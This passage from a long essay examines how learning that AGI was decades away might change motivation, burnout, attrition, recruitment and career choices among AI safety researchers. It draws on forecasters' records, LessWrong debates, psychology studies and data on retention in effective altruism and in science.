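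Kokotajlo was interested in AGI when he thought it was about fifty years away, which fits the idea that curiosity doesn't depend on the date. But the list of his forecasts omits the jobs he held before OpenAI, so it doesn't show how much time he spent on the subject in 2018. His forecasts also mostly got shorter, and someone who grows more involved as a danger approaches won't necessarily lose interest at the same rate if it recedes, because by then he has colleagues, expertise and a reputation in the subject. Between early 2025 and January 2026, his median forecast moved from 2027 to the end of 2030. He continued the same work throughout, and wrote on a forum that lengthening his forecast felt good. He had also become the head of an organisation devoted to the question, which gave him many reasons to stay.

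Lifland's record suggests that working on AI safety can also affect when someone expects AGI. He started thinking about AGI in 2018 but spent little time on it. In 2021 his median was about 2060, partly because he assumed that people in AI safety were biased or selected towards early dates. By mid-2024 he was working on the scenario with some of those people, and his median was 2035. He couldn't fully remember why he had moved it, but he thought it was at least partly because he was "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Some people work on safety because they expect AGI soon, but if Lifland's experience is common, others expect it soon partly because of their colleagues. The others might not leave if they heard a later forecast from outside, because they might not believe it.

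Neither man was ever certain that AGI was far off. When a reader asked about the December model, one of its authors explained that later forecasts also tend to be less confident, because the probability is spread over more years. A median that moves from 2028 to 2030 therefore still leaves a substantial chance that AGI arrives early.

### The cost of a missed date

Toner has worried that missed dates will damage the field's credibility. This could hurt motivation even if no researcher cares about dates, because funders, officials and potential recruits would stop listening. Sacks was already citing GPT-5 to question the field's credibility in 2025, more than a year before the date in the title of AI 2027.

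When the December model came out, several newspapers reported that its creators had pushed back the end of humanity. *The Guardian* and others compared 2027, previously the most likely year, with a typical output of the new model, which made the delay look larger than the change in anyone's median. The AI Futures Project wrote to each publication. One replied, and denied that its article contained any mistake. In a comment on the December forecast, a reader of the group's blog who had relied on the scenario complained of a four-year delay, "from 2027 to 2031", and had lost some trust in the group's forecasting. The reader seems to have made the same comparison as the newspapers, but still supported the group's work and expected AGI soon.

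Another reader wrote there that the scenario "was what got me to take AI safety seriously". An early date in a title can bring people in, but they are probably the ones most likely to feel cheated when the year passes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI hype, sees wider damage. He argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that talk of imminent AGI mainly gave AI companies power they hadn't earned. He still wants society to work much harder on AI safety and, like Toner, doesn't consider 10 or 20 years a long time to prepare.

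Events since then have supported the early forecasts more than their critics. Todd found that those who were too optimistic about AI's progress were mostly the heads of AI companies, and they were only slightly off. What they expected within six months usually took between six and 18. Anyone who relaxed in late 2025 because Sacks said the danger had been disproved would have had to change their mind within months.

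The worry now applies to more people, because more expect something drastic in 2027 than did when the scenario came out. Tadepalli points out that METR measured only how fast AI research is speeding up. An AI that excels at that research might still get stuck on other kinds of work because it lacks data from outside the field, and superintelligence could then take much longer. Mowshowitz advises making plans that work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027.

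A missed date might also mean that the warning worked. The forecasters assumed in November that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, but in the same post they asked companies to slow it down. If the companies agree, 2027 could end without superintelligence as a result, and critics could still say the forecasters were wrong again.

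## The proposal to reconsider alarm about AI in 2028

Two months after *AI 2027* came out, Valentine published *Consider chilling out in 2028* on LessWrong. He proposed that if January 2028 felt "basically like it does today", people worried about AI should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He wrote mostly about how LessWrong members felt and talked. He accepted that the danger was real, but doubted that it justified so much desperation.

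Valentine compared his proposal to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if its price falls to a set level. Investors set the level beforehand because they don't trust their judgment while they are losing money. Valentine expected people to say in 2028 that timelines had turned out a little longer but AGI was now imminent, and to be as frightened as ever. A friend of his had compared this to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise in pitch forever but actually loops. Valentine didn't ask anyone to stop being alarmed in 2025, and he had preordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

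Forecasts shortened sharply in November 2026, so January 2028 now seems unlikely to feel like June 2025. But Valentine's case against prolonged alarm doesn't depend on the year, and it would matter more if everyone knew AGI was decades away.

### A burning house and a sinking one

Valentine thinks the community around LessWrong has had much the same strategy for about twenty years, which is to frighten people into donating money, frightening others or sometimes going into alignment research. He thinks this strategy makes sense for people trapped in a burning house. If the house is instead sinking into quicksand over decades, the people inside are in just as much danger, but nobody can keep up a fight-or-flight response for that long. Unless someone finds a way out soon, the house still sinks, and the people inside are also exhausted and scared.

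Valentine gives little evidence for the premises of this argument. Fear was never the only thing that brought people in, since some arrived through Harry Potter fan fiction. It's also unclear how long fear can keep someone going. In his LessWrong profile, Valentine writes that he had been trying to save the world for about a decade when he co-founded CFAR in 2012, and that he left in 2018. In 2020 he realised that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". If fear drove him for most of that time, it lasted about sixteen years, long enough for a good deal of research. His experience may also have made him too ready to see the same addiction in other people.

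One reader commenting on *Consider chilling out in 2028* replied that the house had indeed been sinking for decades, but was now on fire. This reader accepts the analogy and disagrees only about the date. If AGI were known to be forty years away, the reader would presumably agree with the post that frightening people was the wrong way to recruit.

Others disagree about whether early dates help with recruiting. A commenter on *Enough about AI timelines* thought that such dates create panic and lead people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence. Another replied that they only sometimes cause panic, and that a specific forecast can help people who see advanced AI as vaguely inevitable.

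Valentine also blames fear for bad behaviour. He had seen people deceive others about the purpose of their projects, argue that the ends justified the means, and call outsiders "NPCs", after video game characters that no player controls. He admits that he hasn't always behaved well himself. Some of the frantic effort may have brought AGI closer, and he thinks CFAR's main contribution was arguably its role in inspiring Elon Musk to create OpenAI. People with forty years until AGI would have a much weaker excuse for cutting corners, so a late date would remove some motivation that isn't worth keeping.

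He wanted hope to replace the fear. If a toddler is about to chew a toxic marker, he writes, it's easier to hand over a colourful whisk than to get the child to stop wanting the marker. He had seen no shared vision of a good future in the community since the one that excited him in 2011. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the team behind *AI 2027*, has since offered something like one. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree on a verified deal to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade spent solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. People who pursue this plan are working to delay superintelligence. That goal can motivate them while the date is still uncertain, but they would have less to work for if they learned that the delay was coming anyway.

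### Is the alarm about AI?

In the most disputed part of his essay, Valentine conjectures that some very clever people suffered a trauma in infancy, before they had words or even a sense of time, and that it colours how everything looks to them. He suggests that AI gives their distress a plausible focus, and that the alarm grows when they get together and agree that things are terrible, because they feel heard but not comforted. His parents had grown up with warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and later heard similar fears about overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug and the Mayan calendar. His father thought people were projecting their fear of death onto the world, and Valentine's conjecture is a version of that idea.

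Valentine wasn't sure this was happening on LessWrong at all. He said in the discussion that he didn't care much about the trauma in particular. More broadly, he suspected that frightening predictions spread partly because they are frightening.

Several readers objected that the psychology of people who worry about AI doesn't affect whether they are right. One wrote that the danger of building superintelligence without a reliable way to shape its behaviour didn't depend on whether Hinton, Bengio or Russell "were held as a baby". That is a good reply to anyone who uses the conjecture to dismiss the risk, but Valentine doesn't use it that way. Another reader claimed to be grimmer and more traumatised than most people on the forum, but to have much longer timelines. This reader is a counterexample to the idea that distress always makes AGI seem near, though one person can't refute the conjecture.

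How people would react to learning that AGI was decades away depends partly on where their alarm comes from. If Valentine is right, the news might not relieve them for long, because their distress predates AI and could attach itself to something else. Another reader suspected that apocalypse appeals to people as an excuse, since unpaid bills and dirty dishes hardly matter if the world is about to end. People who want that excuse might not welcome the news. The reader with the long timelines attributed much of the alarm to loneliness, and pictured people "huddling around the fire" of a shared worry. Those people might stay as long as their friends did, whatever the forecast.

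Researchers could test some of this fairly easily. One commenter suggested giving people the PANAS, a standard mood questionnaire, to see whether they feel worse once convinced of the risk from AI and better if they stop believing in it. Another suggested looking at what people pay attention to. This commenter argued that timelines matter much more emotionally than they do for deciding what to work on, while research into the inner workings of AI models matters much more for that decision than it does emotionally. The commenter guessed that most people involved in AI safety are drawn to whatever is emotionally gripping. Nobody has counted how many are, but if the guess is right, a late date for AGI would change the field's mood more than its reasons for working.

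### Resting now or resting later

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that 2028 was the wrong year for a test. Most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037. He estimated that under about 80% of the predictions people had registered, it would make no sense to relax if nothing had happened by 2028.

If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2028, forecasts should still change somewhat. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving before 2028 and a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2034. If 2028 begins without it, the chance of AGI by the end of 2034 falls from 50% to 30/80, or about 38%, which is hardly enough to justify quitting. Another reader pointed out that a delay is evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but very little evidence about how dangerous it will be.

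Valentine said he hadn't known that so many people expected AGI in the 2030s, since almost everyone he heard was worried about the next few years. He conceded that choosing a date was much harder than he had thought. But he worried that if nobody would reconsider for a decade, there could be "an awful lot of pointless suffering and wasted talent."

Another commenter wanted to reverse the order, with people relaxing more now and "sprint[ing] harder as the end gets near", while a few always sprinted in case the end came early. This commenter had already slowed down, largely because of burnout, but would try to push past normal limits if AGI were a year away. The commenter said anyone who thought AGI was less than two years away should ignore the advice.

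An example shows why the timing matters. Suppose a researcher can work at 150% of her normal rate for 18 months, but then needs a year off to recover. By the end of the sprint she has done 27 months of work, nine more than a colleague who kept a steady pace. The colleague catches up nine months later and is three months ahead by the time she returns. So her sprint puts her ahead only if AGI arrives within 27 months of its start. If AGI were decades away, she would get more done by working steadily.

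Real sprints can go worse than that. One person argued that hard work now had more leverage than hard work later, because the world was just waking up to AI and powerful interests would soon be entrenched. But when this person tried working harder, expecting to burn out afterwards, the burnout came immediately. Another described a student who had planned to work on alignment and came to believe that everyone had to work at full speed or die. The student took on far too much, had a complete breakdown and gave up. This is a second-hand story about one person, but in it the field lost a recruit because of the urgency.

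Ben, a long-time member of the community, did not see himself in any of this. He had been working about as hard as he knew how since around 2015, and had never managed to work harder just by deciding to. He thought he would work the same way if his timelines shortened by 5 years or lengthened by 15. He took two to four weeks of holiday a year because there was so much he wanted to build, and said that would be true even "if I had 30-year timelines." He worked 50 hours some weeks and 70 in others, depending on what his projects and the people waiting for them required.

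Ben's answer is more informative than most answers to hypothetical questions because he describes how his effort varies. If his hours depend on users and event dates, those pressures would remain even if AGI were decades away. But he could be wrong about himself. Valentine says he didn't realise how he had been using fear until two years after he left CFAR.

Kokotajlo has described how he felt when his own forecast changed. Someone asked whether *AI 2027* used an early date to scare people. He replied that he had thought the timeline was that short, and Lifland likewise told AXRP that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo added that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to have lengthening timelines again, which hadn't happened between 2020 and 2024. He kept working, so feeling some relief evidently didn't end his motivation, though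 his forecast had lengthened by only about a year.

### Experiments on fear and deadlines

Psychologists have studied whether frightening people makes them act, often using messages about health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 papers, covering 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The frightening messages shifted a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average, which puts the average frightened person ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. The effect is modest but in the direction recruiters want, and the review found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

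Two details of that review support Valentine more. Fear worked better for one-off actions than for repeated ones, and a research career takes repeated effort. So fear might help get someone to donate or fill in an application, but work poorly for keeping them in research for twenty years. The review also found larger effects when the message told people they could do something about the danger. Very early dates can undermine that belief. Habryka thought that AGI within five years would be "really very hard" to deal with, and saw much more hope if it was 5 to 15 years away. Someone who hears that AGI is forty years off has less to fear but more reason to think humanity can cope. However, if Barnett is right about early research, she may doubt that her own work will help.

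Deadlines motivate people partly by being close. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, gave 60 students three texts to proofread over three weeks. Some had a deadline each week, some had a single deadline at the end, and some set their own. The students with weekly deadlines found the most errors, followed by those who set their own, then those with only the final deadline. The study was small, the task was dull and paid, and three weeks is much shorter than thirty years. Still, the result fits Ben's account, in which nearer commitments motivate people in a way that a distant date can't. Researchers would still have conferences, grant reports and colleagues waiting for a draft if AGI were due in 2066.

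Deadlines also affect how groups work. For *Time and Transition in Work Teams*, Gersick (1988) followed eight teams through projects lasting between a week and six months. Each team changed its approach about halfway between its first meeting and its deadline, regardless of how long it had. A research field has no first meeting and no manager to set its deadline, so this finding is a poor basis for predicting a burst of alignment research at the halfway point in 2046. But the teams' pace depended on how much of their time had passed, and people who have just learned that they have forty years are at the start of theirs.

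Climate campaigners have already argued about living with a public deadline. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, found that holding warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Many campaigners turned this into "twelve years" to save the planet. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues argued that this kind of rhetoric is dangerous and that the panel should openly challenge it, but they didn't measure anyone's motivation. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Cutting emissions will still be worthwhile after 2030, because each extra tenth of a degree does more harm, whereas an AI takeover may leave nothing to work on. People in AI safety therefore have a better reason to take a date seriously, provided that they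 have the right one.

The evidence closest to AI comes from *Creating Artificial Intelligence* (Hagtvedt, 2019), a doctoral dissertation based on interviews with people developing new AI technologies. They foresaw both good and bad results from their work and had mixed feelings about it. Some coped by concentrating on the present or on the benefits, which made the possible harms feel distant, and they carried on without restricting what they built. Most set themselves limits meant to keep their creations beneficial, controllable or reliable. These limits seemed to let them engage more fully with the work, although some of the bad feelings remained.

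Hagtvedt did not study safety researchers or compare people with different timelines, and interviews can't show that the limits caused the engagement. But her findings suggest that worry can support steady work if people have something useful to do about it. They also suggest that a late date could be risky, because developers who already cope by keeping the harms at a distance would find that easier if AGI really were fifty years away, and might see even less need for limits.

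A distant date for AGI would probably reduce both the urgency and the strain that AI safety researchers feel. Recruitment would suffer most, because joining often begins with a single decision, which fear can prompt. Sprints would also become rarer. For people already in the field with projects they like, the relief could easily outweigh the lost urgency, so they might work fewer 70-hour weeks but stay for more years. The people most at risk of leaving are those driven mainly by fear, some of whom, like Valentine, may not yet realize that fear is their main motive.

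## Burnout, leaving and how many would remain after thirty years

Some people in AI safety who would otherwise burn out might stay if learning that AGI was decades away made them calmer. How much this would help depends on how many people leave now and whether AGI is what exhausts them. In 2026 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes self-improvement tools, surveyed people who work on existential risk, AI safety and other large problems. 45% of respondents had considered cutting back or leaving because the work was psychologically difficult.

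### Sixty to 110 tired people

Spencer Greenberg, who founded Clearer Thinking, described the results to 80,000 Hours in an interview recorded that June. The typical respondent reported six problems. The most common were difficulty switching off from work (68%), imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). About half (52%) said their difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately. But very few seemed to have clinical depression or an anxiety disorder, and most were still working despite their difficulties.

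The survey is only a rough guide to people in AI safety. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, and Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, puts the sample at about 80. They were mostly aged 25 to 45, with less than ten years in their field. Clearer Thinking's open invitation also mentioned climate change, animal welfare and global health, and Greenberg gave no separate figures for AI safety. The invitation said the survey was about psychological challenges, which probably attracted people who had them. People who had already left their field could take part, but they were less likely to see the invitation. Even if the 80 had been a random sample, the 45% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

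A late date for AGI would relieve some of these problems more than others. Therapists told Rodriguez about clients who lived in a constant low-grade emergency and compulsively checked the news. They would presumably feel better if the news stopped mattering for a few decades. Fear of death also depends on the date, but only 22% of respondents reported it. Guilt might hardly change. One respondent explained that the world's need is effectively unlimited, so "'I did enough today' almost never arrives." That would still be true if AGI were due in 2066, and it is already true in animal welfare work, which has no deadline.

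Rodriguez has motives that wouldn't change if AGI were decades away. She told Greenberg that fear motivates her a lot, and described it as fear of disappointing people and of being judged. She also admitted that she works hard partly because she wants her manager to think well of her. Her account is a reason not to assume that people in this field are afraid of AI in particular.

### The stakes or the contracts

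People in AI safety disagree about what causes burnout. Some think it's the stakes, because anyone who believes humanity could die can always find a reason to skip a holiday. Others blame long hours, competition for status and insecure jobs, which also make young academics miserable. This second explanation may be worth taking seriously partly because it is less flattering to people in the field.

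Figures from academia look similar. In *Nature*'s 2020 survey of about 7,600 postdocs, 51% had considered leaving because of mental health concerns related to their work. Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues (2021) combined studies of doctoral students and estimated that 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression and 17% of anxiety. Greenberg's respondents may be doing better than the doctoral students, since so few of them seemed to have a clinical disorder. But the questionnaires differ, and *Nature*'s respondents, like Greenberg's, chose whether to take part.

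Postdocs and people in AI safety may be unhappy for different reasons. Academia pays postdocs badly and has far more of them than permanent jobs, whereas AI safety is growing and has generous funders. If people in AI safety are nearly as unhappy as postdocs despite those advantages, the stakes of their work might be part of the reason.

Many AI safety jobs are insecure, which weakens that argument. The main MATS programme lasts 12 weeks, and about three-quarters of fellows then continue for another 6 to 12 months. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an analysis of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 29% of respondents were doing alignment research independently, which often means living on grants. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and now found short-term grants "too stressful".

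A fairly simple study, which nobody seems to have done, could help to settle this. It would compare people with permanent jobs to people on short grants who expect AGI at about the same time and think it equally dangerous. If those on short grants were much more exhausted, the contracts would be a large part of the problem.

Whether researchers would feel less strain if AGI were known to be decades away depends on what causes the strain. If it comes mostly from the stakes, the news should bring some relief. If it comes from insecure jobs, the effect depends on funders. A funder who expects AGI in 2066 has good reason to offer ten-year posts, which make little sense to one who expects it in 2030. But the same funder might decide that AI safety can wait, which would leave researchers less worried about AI but more worried about their income.

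### People who have actually left

Many people who think about leaving a job stay in it, so the 45% is a poor guide to how many leave. MATS reported in its advertisement for the summer 2026 programme that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. It had trained 446 people by then. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* also found about 80% for the nine fellowships combined, though its author had classified people's jobs quickly, partly with AI tools, and called the figure "directional".

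Both figures are probably too high. The analysis of nine fellowships relied on LinkedIn profiles that mentioned a fellowship, which its author estimated covered between a third and a half of all alumni. It found only 218 people from MATS. A reader suspected that some of the others had left AI and removed the fellowship from their profiles because it no longer impressed anyone. Respondents to a later MATS alumni survey, from 2025, were heavily skewed towards the engaged and successful, according to an analysis of that survey.

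In the 2024 survey, 78% of the 72 alumni who replied were working on alignment. Those 72 were 46% of the people who had taken part up to summer 2023, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left, to 90%, if they had all stayed.

These figures also don't give an attrition rate, because the alumni finished at different times. If the average person had finished two years earlier, 80% remaining would mean that about 11% left each year, and if it was three years, about 7%. Some of those counted as having left may never have had a job in the field. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* lists the share still working in AI safety one, two and three years after a fellowship as a question that the same data could answer.

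In the few first-hand accounts of leaving, people hardly mention when they expected AGI. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes a four-year attempt to become an independent researcher. Paul Christiano funded the writer for nine months. Two grant-making funds then turned the writer down, and no organisation that the writer knew of would hire someone to work remotely. The writer had settled on $5,000 a month, which also had to cover social insurance and savings for periods without a grant. The writer blames nobody else, concedes not having built the right relationships or produced results that were obviously good enough, and urges others to stay in the field.

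This person still thought the work was worth doing and stopped because nobody would pay for it. The MATS alumnus who found short-term grants too stressful had also begun to doubt that the field needed one more applicant. Neither would necessarily have stayed longer if AGI had seemed closer. But these accounts come from years when forecasts mostly moved AGI closer, so they can't show how many people would leave if forecasts moved it much further away. People who lose interest also write fewer farewell posts than people who wanted to stay.

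### Five years in effective altruism

Effective altruism has better data than AI safety on how long people stay, and many people came to AI safety through it. About 1,500 people took the movement's 2014 survey. In the 2018 survey, 885 respondents said they had joined by 2014, which is 59% as many. In *EA Survey 2018*, Wildeford estimates from comparisons like this that about 60% of people stay for four to five years. Matching people by email address gave only about 16%, which he thinks is mostly because people change addresses or don't give them. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, lost about 5.8% of its members a year, which would leave 74% after five years.

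In *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift* (2018), charity founder Joey Savoie reports an informal count of 38 people he knew, roughly half of whom had drifted away from their earlier commitment within five years. Of the 16 who had been giving about half their income, or making an equivalent effort, seven had cut down, though apparently only two had stopped altogether. Most of the people he talked to had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic in the long term, which is a good reason to distrust any questionnaire in which AI safety researchers say they will continue until 2056.

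Savoie found no single reason for the drift, but it often involved changes in people's lives, such as a first job, a new city, marriage or children. Rodriguez mentioned that some people who work on existential risk delay having children, or decide against it, because the next few years could be the most important of their careers. Few people can delay having children for thirty years, so a researcher who learned that AGI was decades away might sensibly start a family, and then have less time for AI safety without being any less worried about it.

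Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours was more optimistic. In *More empirical data on value drift* (2020), he reviewed six sets of estimates and found that people with close ties to the movement rarely left. Of 69 people who attended a weekend retreat in 2014, about 10 had dropped out six years later, but only one of the 24 speakers had. He also hadn't noticed people leaving when they had children, though most of the movement was under 35 at the time.

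If the same share *a* of the remaining people leaves every year, the share still there after *T* years is (1 − *a*)^*T*. At 5% a year, 21% remain after 30 years, and at 10%, 4% do. The next table applies this formula to Todd's estimates of how many people drop out or become less involved within five years. The last two columns are calculated from his figures.

| Group in effective altruism | Gone or less involved after 5 years | Equivalent yearly rate | Remaining after 30 years at that rate |
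| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly engaged, with close social ties | 10% | 2.1% | 53% |
| The 2,000 or so most engaged | 20% | 4.4% | 26% |
| Enthusiastic, with weaker social ties | 30% | 6.9% | 12% |
| Pledged to give, but otherwise not very involved | 40% | 9.7% | 5% |

Todd wouldn't extend his figures in this way, because he expects people to leave more slowly the longer they have been involved. In his example for the most engaged group, 10% leave in the first five years, 7% of the rest leave in the next five, and 15% of those remaining leave over the following twenty. That would leave 71% after thirty years (0.90 × 0.93 × 0.85), compared with 53% in the table.

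The yearly rate of leaving can fall even if no one becomes more committed. If half the people in a field have a 2% chance of leaving each year and the other half have a 15% chance, the field loses 8.5% in the first year. After ten years most of the second group has left, four-fifths of those remaining belong to the first, and the yearly loss is down to about 4.5%. After thirty years 28% of the original people are still there, compared with 7% if the loss had stayed at 8.5%. Similarly, news that AGI was decades away would probably cause a burst of departures among people who had joined because of the date, followed by much slower losses among everyone else.

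All of Todd's estimates assume that effective altruism continues in roughly the same form. Two years later, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* reports that satisfaction with the movement fell afterwards, though it remained positive overall. Learning that AGI was decades away could be a similar shock, because the news would reach everyone at once. If Todd is right that friends and colleagues keep people involved, each departure would make it easier for others to leave, and retention rates from calmer years would overestimate how many people stay.

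### Scientists leave too

Most scientists work on problems with no deadline, so their careers give some idea of how many people would leave AI safety even if the date of AGI didn't matter to them. *Quantifying attrition in science* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024) followed 142,776 scientists in 38 countries who first published in 2000. About a third had stopped publishing within five years, and about half within ten.

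Kwiek and Szymula (2024) also studied biologists over a longer period. In biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology, about 70% of men were still publishing after 5 years, 50% after 10 and 30% after 19. For women the figures were 60%, 40% and 20%. About 7% of the remaining men stopped publishing each year in the first five years, and between 5% and 6% did so each year after the tenth. Todd expects the yearly loss to fall much more than this among committed altruists. If the later rates continued, about 16% of the men and 9% of the women would still be publishing after thirty years.

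A biologist who moves to a drug company and stops publishing counts as having left, even if she does the same work. Many AI safety researchers publish little in journals, or move between companies, governments and nonprofits without leaving the field, so these figures may overstate how many people would leave AI safety. Still, if four-fifths of today's researchers had left by 2056, a late date for AGI needn't be the reason, since biologists stop publishing in journals at about that rate anyway.

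*Changing demographics of scientific careers* (Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh, 2018) found that careers in astronomy, ecology and robotics have become much shorter. In the 1960s it took 35 years for half of a group of new scientists to leave the field, but by the 2010s it took five. Over the same period, the share of scientists who never led a publication in their whole careers rose from 25% to 60%.

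If people leave at a constant rate, a cohort that loses half its members in 35 years loses 2% a year, and 55% would remain after thirty years. If it loses half in five years, it loses 13% a year, and fewer than 2% would remain. Astronomers probably began leaving sooner because astronomy came to rely on people in temporary jobs, not because they became so much less interested in stars. This makes insecure contracts a more plausible explanation of strain in AI safety, at least as a reason why people leave. If AI safety had to last for decades, permanent jobs might keep more people in it than any argument about the importance of the far future.

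### Replacing the people who go

After thirty years, nearly any field consists mostly of people who weren't there at the start. AI safety had an estimated 1,100 people in 2025. If 10% of them left each year, about 47 would remain after thirty years, and if 5% left each year, about 236 would. Some of the older researchers would have retired by then, however motivated they were.

The size of the field therefore also depends on recruitment. It settles at the number of yearly recruits divided by the yearly attrition rate, so at 10% attrition, it takes 110 recruits a year to sustain 1,100 people. The table compares two ways such a field might react to learning that AGI was decades away. In the first, a third of the staff leave at once but recruitment continues at 110 a year. In the second, nobody leaves because of the news but recruitment halves. Ordinary attrition is 10% a year in both.

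| Years after the news | A third of staff leave at once | Recruitment halves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 733 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 883 | 875 |
| 10 | 972 | 742 |
| 30 | 1,084 | 573 |

The field that loses a third of its people at once is smaller at first, but within five years it is the larger of the two, and after thirty years it is almost twice the size of the other. The size of the AI safety field in 2056 depends little on how determined the people working in it now are, and much more on whether 25-year-olds in the 2030s and 2040s want to join.

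Better retention still matters if it extends to newcomers, because halving the attrition rate increases the field's eventual size as much as doubling recruitment does. If a later AGI date deterred 30% of recruits but also reduced strain enough to lower attrition from 10% to 7%, the field would stay at 1,100 people (77 recruits / 0.07). That is a large drop in attrition to expect from reduced strain alone, especially if people leave mainly because their grants run out.

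AI safety is also growing, so recruitment could fall somewhat before the field shrank. A field of 1,100 people that grows by 25% a year, the rate Kidd gave for AI safety, while losing 10% of its members a year needs 385 recruits a year. If recruitment fell to half that and stayed there, the field would still grow until it reached about 1,900 people. It would need money to employ them, though, and donors can also lose interest.

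A field can replace people more easily than experience, especially if its conceptual problems take as long to solve as Steinhardt guessed. If 10% of researchers leave each year, 12% of those who start on a twenty-year problem will still be there when it ends. If 5% leave, 36% will. Those who leave will have to teach their successors what they learned, including which ideas failed and why, and researchers who expect AGI in three years have little reason to spend time on that.

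## How expected dates shape who works in the field and on what

A researcher who expects AGI in three years has little reason to write a textbook, but one who expects it in forty may decide that a textbook is the most useful thing she can produce. If everyone learned that AGI was decades away, people could stay in AI safety and work as hard as before, but move to different jobs. The choices of the few people who already expect AGI late hint at what others might do, although two of the clearest examples made opposite choices.

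### Leaving to automate work

In early 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett worked at Epoch AI, a research group that measures and forecasts trends in AI. (Barnett is the sceptic who doubted the value of early safety research in the discussion of Shlegeris's talk.) They compared their forecasts in a recorded conversation. Erdil thought AI able to do any remote job was about 30 years away, and that the economy would take about 35 years to reach sustained growth of more than 5% a year. Barnett expected that growth in 10 to 15 years. They believed that Erdil's timelines were roughly the longest at Epoch and Barnett's roughly the shortest.

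That April they started a company with Tamay Besiroglu, who had co-founded Epoch. In *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced that they would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to allow "the full automation of the economy", and that they wanted its benefits as soon as possible. They promised abundance and much higher living standards, and pointed out that the world's workers earn around $60 trillion a year. By then Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away.

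Many people who worry about AI were appalled. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, told Besiroglu "You are a traitor" (Dyos, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, 2025). Mowshowitz collected calmer objections in *You Better Mechanize*. Anthony Aguirre, who admired the founders' work at Epoch, thought that automating most labour would be a huge loss for most people and would help set off runaway AI progress. Jan Kulveit complained that nobody had a sensible answer to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence as AI takes over their economic roles. Richard Ngo found it jarring that people who had built public measurements of AI were now using that work to speed AI up.

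Unlike those who objected, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who fears general superintelligence, welcomed what he saw as a push towards more specialised AI. Ngo replied that he had hardly ever heard a company pitch a less specialised product, since this one was meant to handle long, vague tasks and coordinate with other people.

It is also unclear whether the founders had left AI safety, because they may never have belonged to it. Besiroglu told Ngo that they had never been part of it. Tao Lin, who had talked to all three over several years, said they discussed safety in good faith but never seemed opposed to faster AI. Ngo still thought they had benefited enough from the safety community to justify his complaint. If Besiroglu and Lin are right, Mechanize is a poor example of people losing motivation to work on safety because they expect AGI to arrive late, since the founders had little of that motivation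 to begin with.

A late date could still have made the company easier to justify. Mowshowitz reasoned that if superintelligence is far enough away, automating ordinary tasks mostly makes life better in the meantime, but if it is close, the same work brings the danger sooner. He disagreed with the founders about which was true. He also thought that they were happy with outcomes he would hate, and that they expected the problems of advanced AI to be remarkably easy to solve. Given all those beliefs, he called their decision "highly overdetermined".

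The founders later published an essay arguing that full automation is coming whatever anyone chooses. Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects this and argues that people can still choose which kinds of technology to develop first. The founders' argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives either, because someone who believes automation is inevitable can use that belief to justify building it at any time.

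### Staying for a problem expected in 2075

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2023), in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, expected AGI even later than Erdil and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. His median was around 2075. He gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40–45% chance in the 45 years after that. He admitted he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would take, and he gave these odds before most of the progress that has since led other people to expect AGI sooner.

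Benson-Tilsen thought that AGI would kill everyone if it came within five years, because nobody would have solved alignment by then. So he wanted most alignment researchers to be open to ideas that might only help in twenty years. He thought that people who could do nothing useful in the next five years, and were likely to spend that time worrying, should work on things that would help in twenty or fifty years.

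His favourite example was making people more intelligent. If alignment is too hard for today's researchers but not for cleverer ones, he argued, getting those people a year sooner is worth almost as much as delaying AGI by a year. Some ways of doing this would take decades. A child born in 2030 with an inherited advantage probably wouldn't start research until the 2050s, so that approach is of little use to anyone who expects AGI in 2033.

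Benson-Tilsen thinks the world is lost if AGI comes early, so almost all the value of his work lies in the cases where it comes late. Suppose a researcher with a similar view gives even odds to AGI within ten years and AGI much later, and believes her work can help only in the later case. Learning that AGI will definitely come late doubles the expected value of her work. The same news cut the expected value by nearly half for the hypothetical researcher described earlier, who thought she could do the most good if AGI came early.

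### Why the dates may not explain either choice

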